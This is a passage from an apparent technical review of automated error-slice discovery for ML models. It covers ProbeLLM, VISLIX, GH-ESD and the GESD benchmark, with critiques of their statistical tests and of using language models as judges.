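The boundaries of the clusters depend on the settings too. Huang and colleagues tried five values for each of HDBSCAN's two main settings. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster in at least one run, they calculated how often the pair did so across all the runs. The averages for four models ranged from 55% to 82%. At 55%, a typical pair is separated, or left unassigned, in almost half the runs, though the team calls the results consistently high.

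Some of the apparent failures may be correct replies scored against wrong reference answers. The annotators accepted the reference answer for 93.6% of the sampled questions. If the other 6.4% of reference answers were wrong and each made a correct reply look like an error, they would account for about 16% of the apparent failures of a model with a 40% error rate.

### One sentence for the whole group

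A good description fits the members of a group and excludes the rest, which can mean either the model's other errors or the inputs it handles correctly. "Parcels with red tape" excludes the classifier's other misses but also fits the 180 successes.

ProbeLLM tries to avoid such overly broad descriptions by including successes in the evidence. For each larger cluster, it selects a few failures near the centre, which represent the main pattern, and a few near the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. A language model then writes a description from all of these. In the warehouse, a missed parcel with glare on its plastic wrap might be paired with a correctly classified parcel whose wrap has no glare. The language model could then narrow "plastic wrap" to "plastic wrap with glare".

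For clusters below a certain size, the program uses only the failures, so their descriptions lack the safeguard. In larger clusters, the most similar success may still differ considerably from the failure, because the search favours areas where the model fails.

On average, the annotators rated the descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for diagnostic usefulness. They saw each description alongside several failures from its cluster, but no successes. They could therefore judge whether it fitted the failures, but had little basis for judging whether it was too broad. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many photographs fitted a description and whether the model really did worse on such photographs. Huang and colleagues don't report a comparable test, in which they would write new questions that fit each description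 and measure the model's accuracy on them.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also clusters errors before describing them, but it counts the successes near each group. It analyses object detectors, which find and mark objects in images. A correct detection is added to an error group if it is closer to the nearest member than members are, on average, to their own nearest neighbours. The program can then estimate how well the detector does in that region of the embedding. The estimate does not extend to everything that fits the written description.

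### GH-ESD: the hypothesis comes first

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by first writing descriptions of possible weaknesses. It then finds the objects that fit each description and tests whether errors become more common as the fit improves. Because the test includes objects that the model handled correctly, it can in principle reject the description "red tape".

The descriptions, or hypotheses, come from two sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, receives a short account of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, captions objects in sample images, and Gemini turns recurring details in the captions into further hypotheses.

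The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B then judges whether each object fits each hypothesis. The program doesn't take a plain yes or no, but uses the raw scores y and n that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no":

match = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ).

If y is 2 and n is 0, the match is 0.88. The program keeps objects with a match above 0.5, sorts them, and moves a window along the list. Within each window, it fits a straight line that predicts error from the match. It accepts the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2.

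This rule can accept a hypothesis by chance. Suppose a window contains five objects with matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the model is wrong only on the last. The slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Larger windows reduce the problem, but picking the steepest of many slopes still favours chance results. To find how steep a slope chance alone produces, an evaluator could shuffle the errors among the objects and repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. It did about as well, and its results held up after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

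The rule can also miss a real weakness. Suppose every plastic-wrapped parcel has a match above 0.95, every other parcel has one below 0.5, and the classifier misses 40% of the wrapped ones however well they match. Among the parcels the program keeps, error doesn't rise with the match, so the slope is flat apart from chance fluctuations. The performance gap would reveal the weakness.

### The GESD benchmark

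Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a benchmark of error groups, to test their program. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three senior researchers studied the pooled errors and defined 42 groups, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters mistaken for trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the groups and correcting their outlines.

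On the 21 detection groups, GH-ESD had the highest precision at every list length:

| Method | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| HiBug2, with Gemini | 77% | 63% | 52% |
| HiBug2, with GPT | 73% | 63% | 53% |
| HiBug, adapted | 34% | 31% | 26% |
| FACTS, adapted | 35% | 28% | 20% |

HiBug2 searches combinations of short tags, such as an object's colour or position, so it can't easily express relations like "partly hidden by a person". FACTS clusters embeddings and was designed for whole images, which puts it at a disadvantage here. On the segmentation groups, GH-ESD's average precision at 10 was 80.5%. It scored 100% on eight groups and 0% on one, which contained surfboards that the model missed when they were on land.

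GESD is tidier than a real dataset because the team replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined groups. All the remaining errors therefore belong to a known pattern, so a method can't be misled by isolated mistakes and gets no credit for finding a weakness that the experts overlooked. This may also affect "very distant cars", one of the team's examples of a rejected hypothesis. If the example comes from GESD and the experts defined no such group, the replacement would have removed most of the relevant errors.

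Most of GH-ESD's success comes from general knowledge. Precision at 10 was 62% with only the hypotheses that Gemini derived from the task description, 21% with only those from the captions, and 73% with both. The program is therefore good at checking difficulties that someone could have predicted. It would be unlikely to propose that parcels from camera 4 are a problem, since neither the task description nor a caption would mention the camera. The trend test contributed less, improving a combined measure of precision and recall by an average of 3.7% over a simple cut-off on error rate.

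Zhang and colleagues also used one accepted hypothesis, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a detector. Further training on all bicycle photographs raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2% to 28.6%. Training that gave more weight to high-loss groups, defined partly by the hypothesis, raised it to 33.6%. But this run also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain some of the larger gain.

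### Language models as writers and judges

The main advantage of using a language model is speed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B checks 1,000 images against a hypothesis in about ten seconds, so it can test hundreds of descriptions on a dataset that would take people months to check. It also applies the same wording to every image, including those the tested model got right, which people rarely have time to inspect.

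The quality of these judgements depends on how the program asks for them. On part of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues got an average precision of 0.47 with the "yes" and "no" scores, 0.23 when the same model stated a number directly, and 0.18 when it was given the options "yes", "no" and "not sure".

Language models judge most reliably when they have a right answer to compare with. In ProbeLLM, annotators agreed with the automatic judge in every sampled case on whether a reply matched the reference answer. Whether a document fits a theme is less clear-cut. *ProxAnn* (2025) compares several language models' judgements with people's, using people's agreement with one another as the benchmark. GPT-4o's judgements correlated most strongly overall with people's, and the smaller Qwen models were a reasonable substitute.

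Some researchers now also give the intruder test to language models. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, has GPT-4 look for the planted word three times per theme. The test still has a right answer, but the result shows what GPT-4 can recognise, which may not be what a person would notice. A model with broad knowledge might spot the obituary theme that most of Hoyle and colleagues' participants missed. That would help an evaluator find hidden patterns, but not predict what a human reviewer will see.

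Automatic scores still disagree with intruder tests when a language model takes the place of people. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares automatic scores with a language model's intruder results on three collections of texts. NPMI, an automatic score, had a rank correlation of 0.63 and 0.67 with the intruder results on two collections, but −0.08 on the third, which contained legal texts. The model's own coherence ratings correlated with its intruder results at between 0.51 and 0.68, so two tests with the same judge can also rank themes differently.

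A language model will describe even a random group of errors. To account for this, an evaluator can mix random groups in with the real ones and have a judge, who doesn't know which is which, match each description to its group. If the judge matches the descriptions of random groups nearly as accurately as those of real groups, a good match is weak evidence of a pattern.

The model that judges the descriptions should also be different from the one that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which discovered descriptions matched the experts' 21 detection groups. It matched 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses to a known group, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. But Gemini had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, and it may favour its own phrasing. The precision figures for GESD are better evidence, because they depend on which objects the annotators had placed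 in each group.
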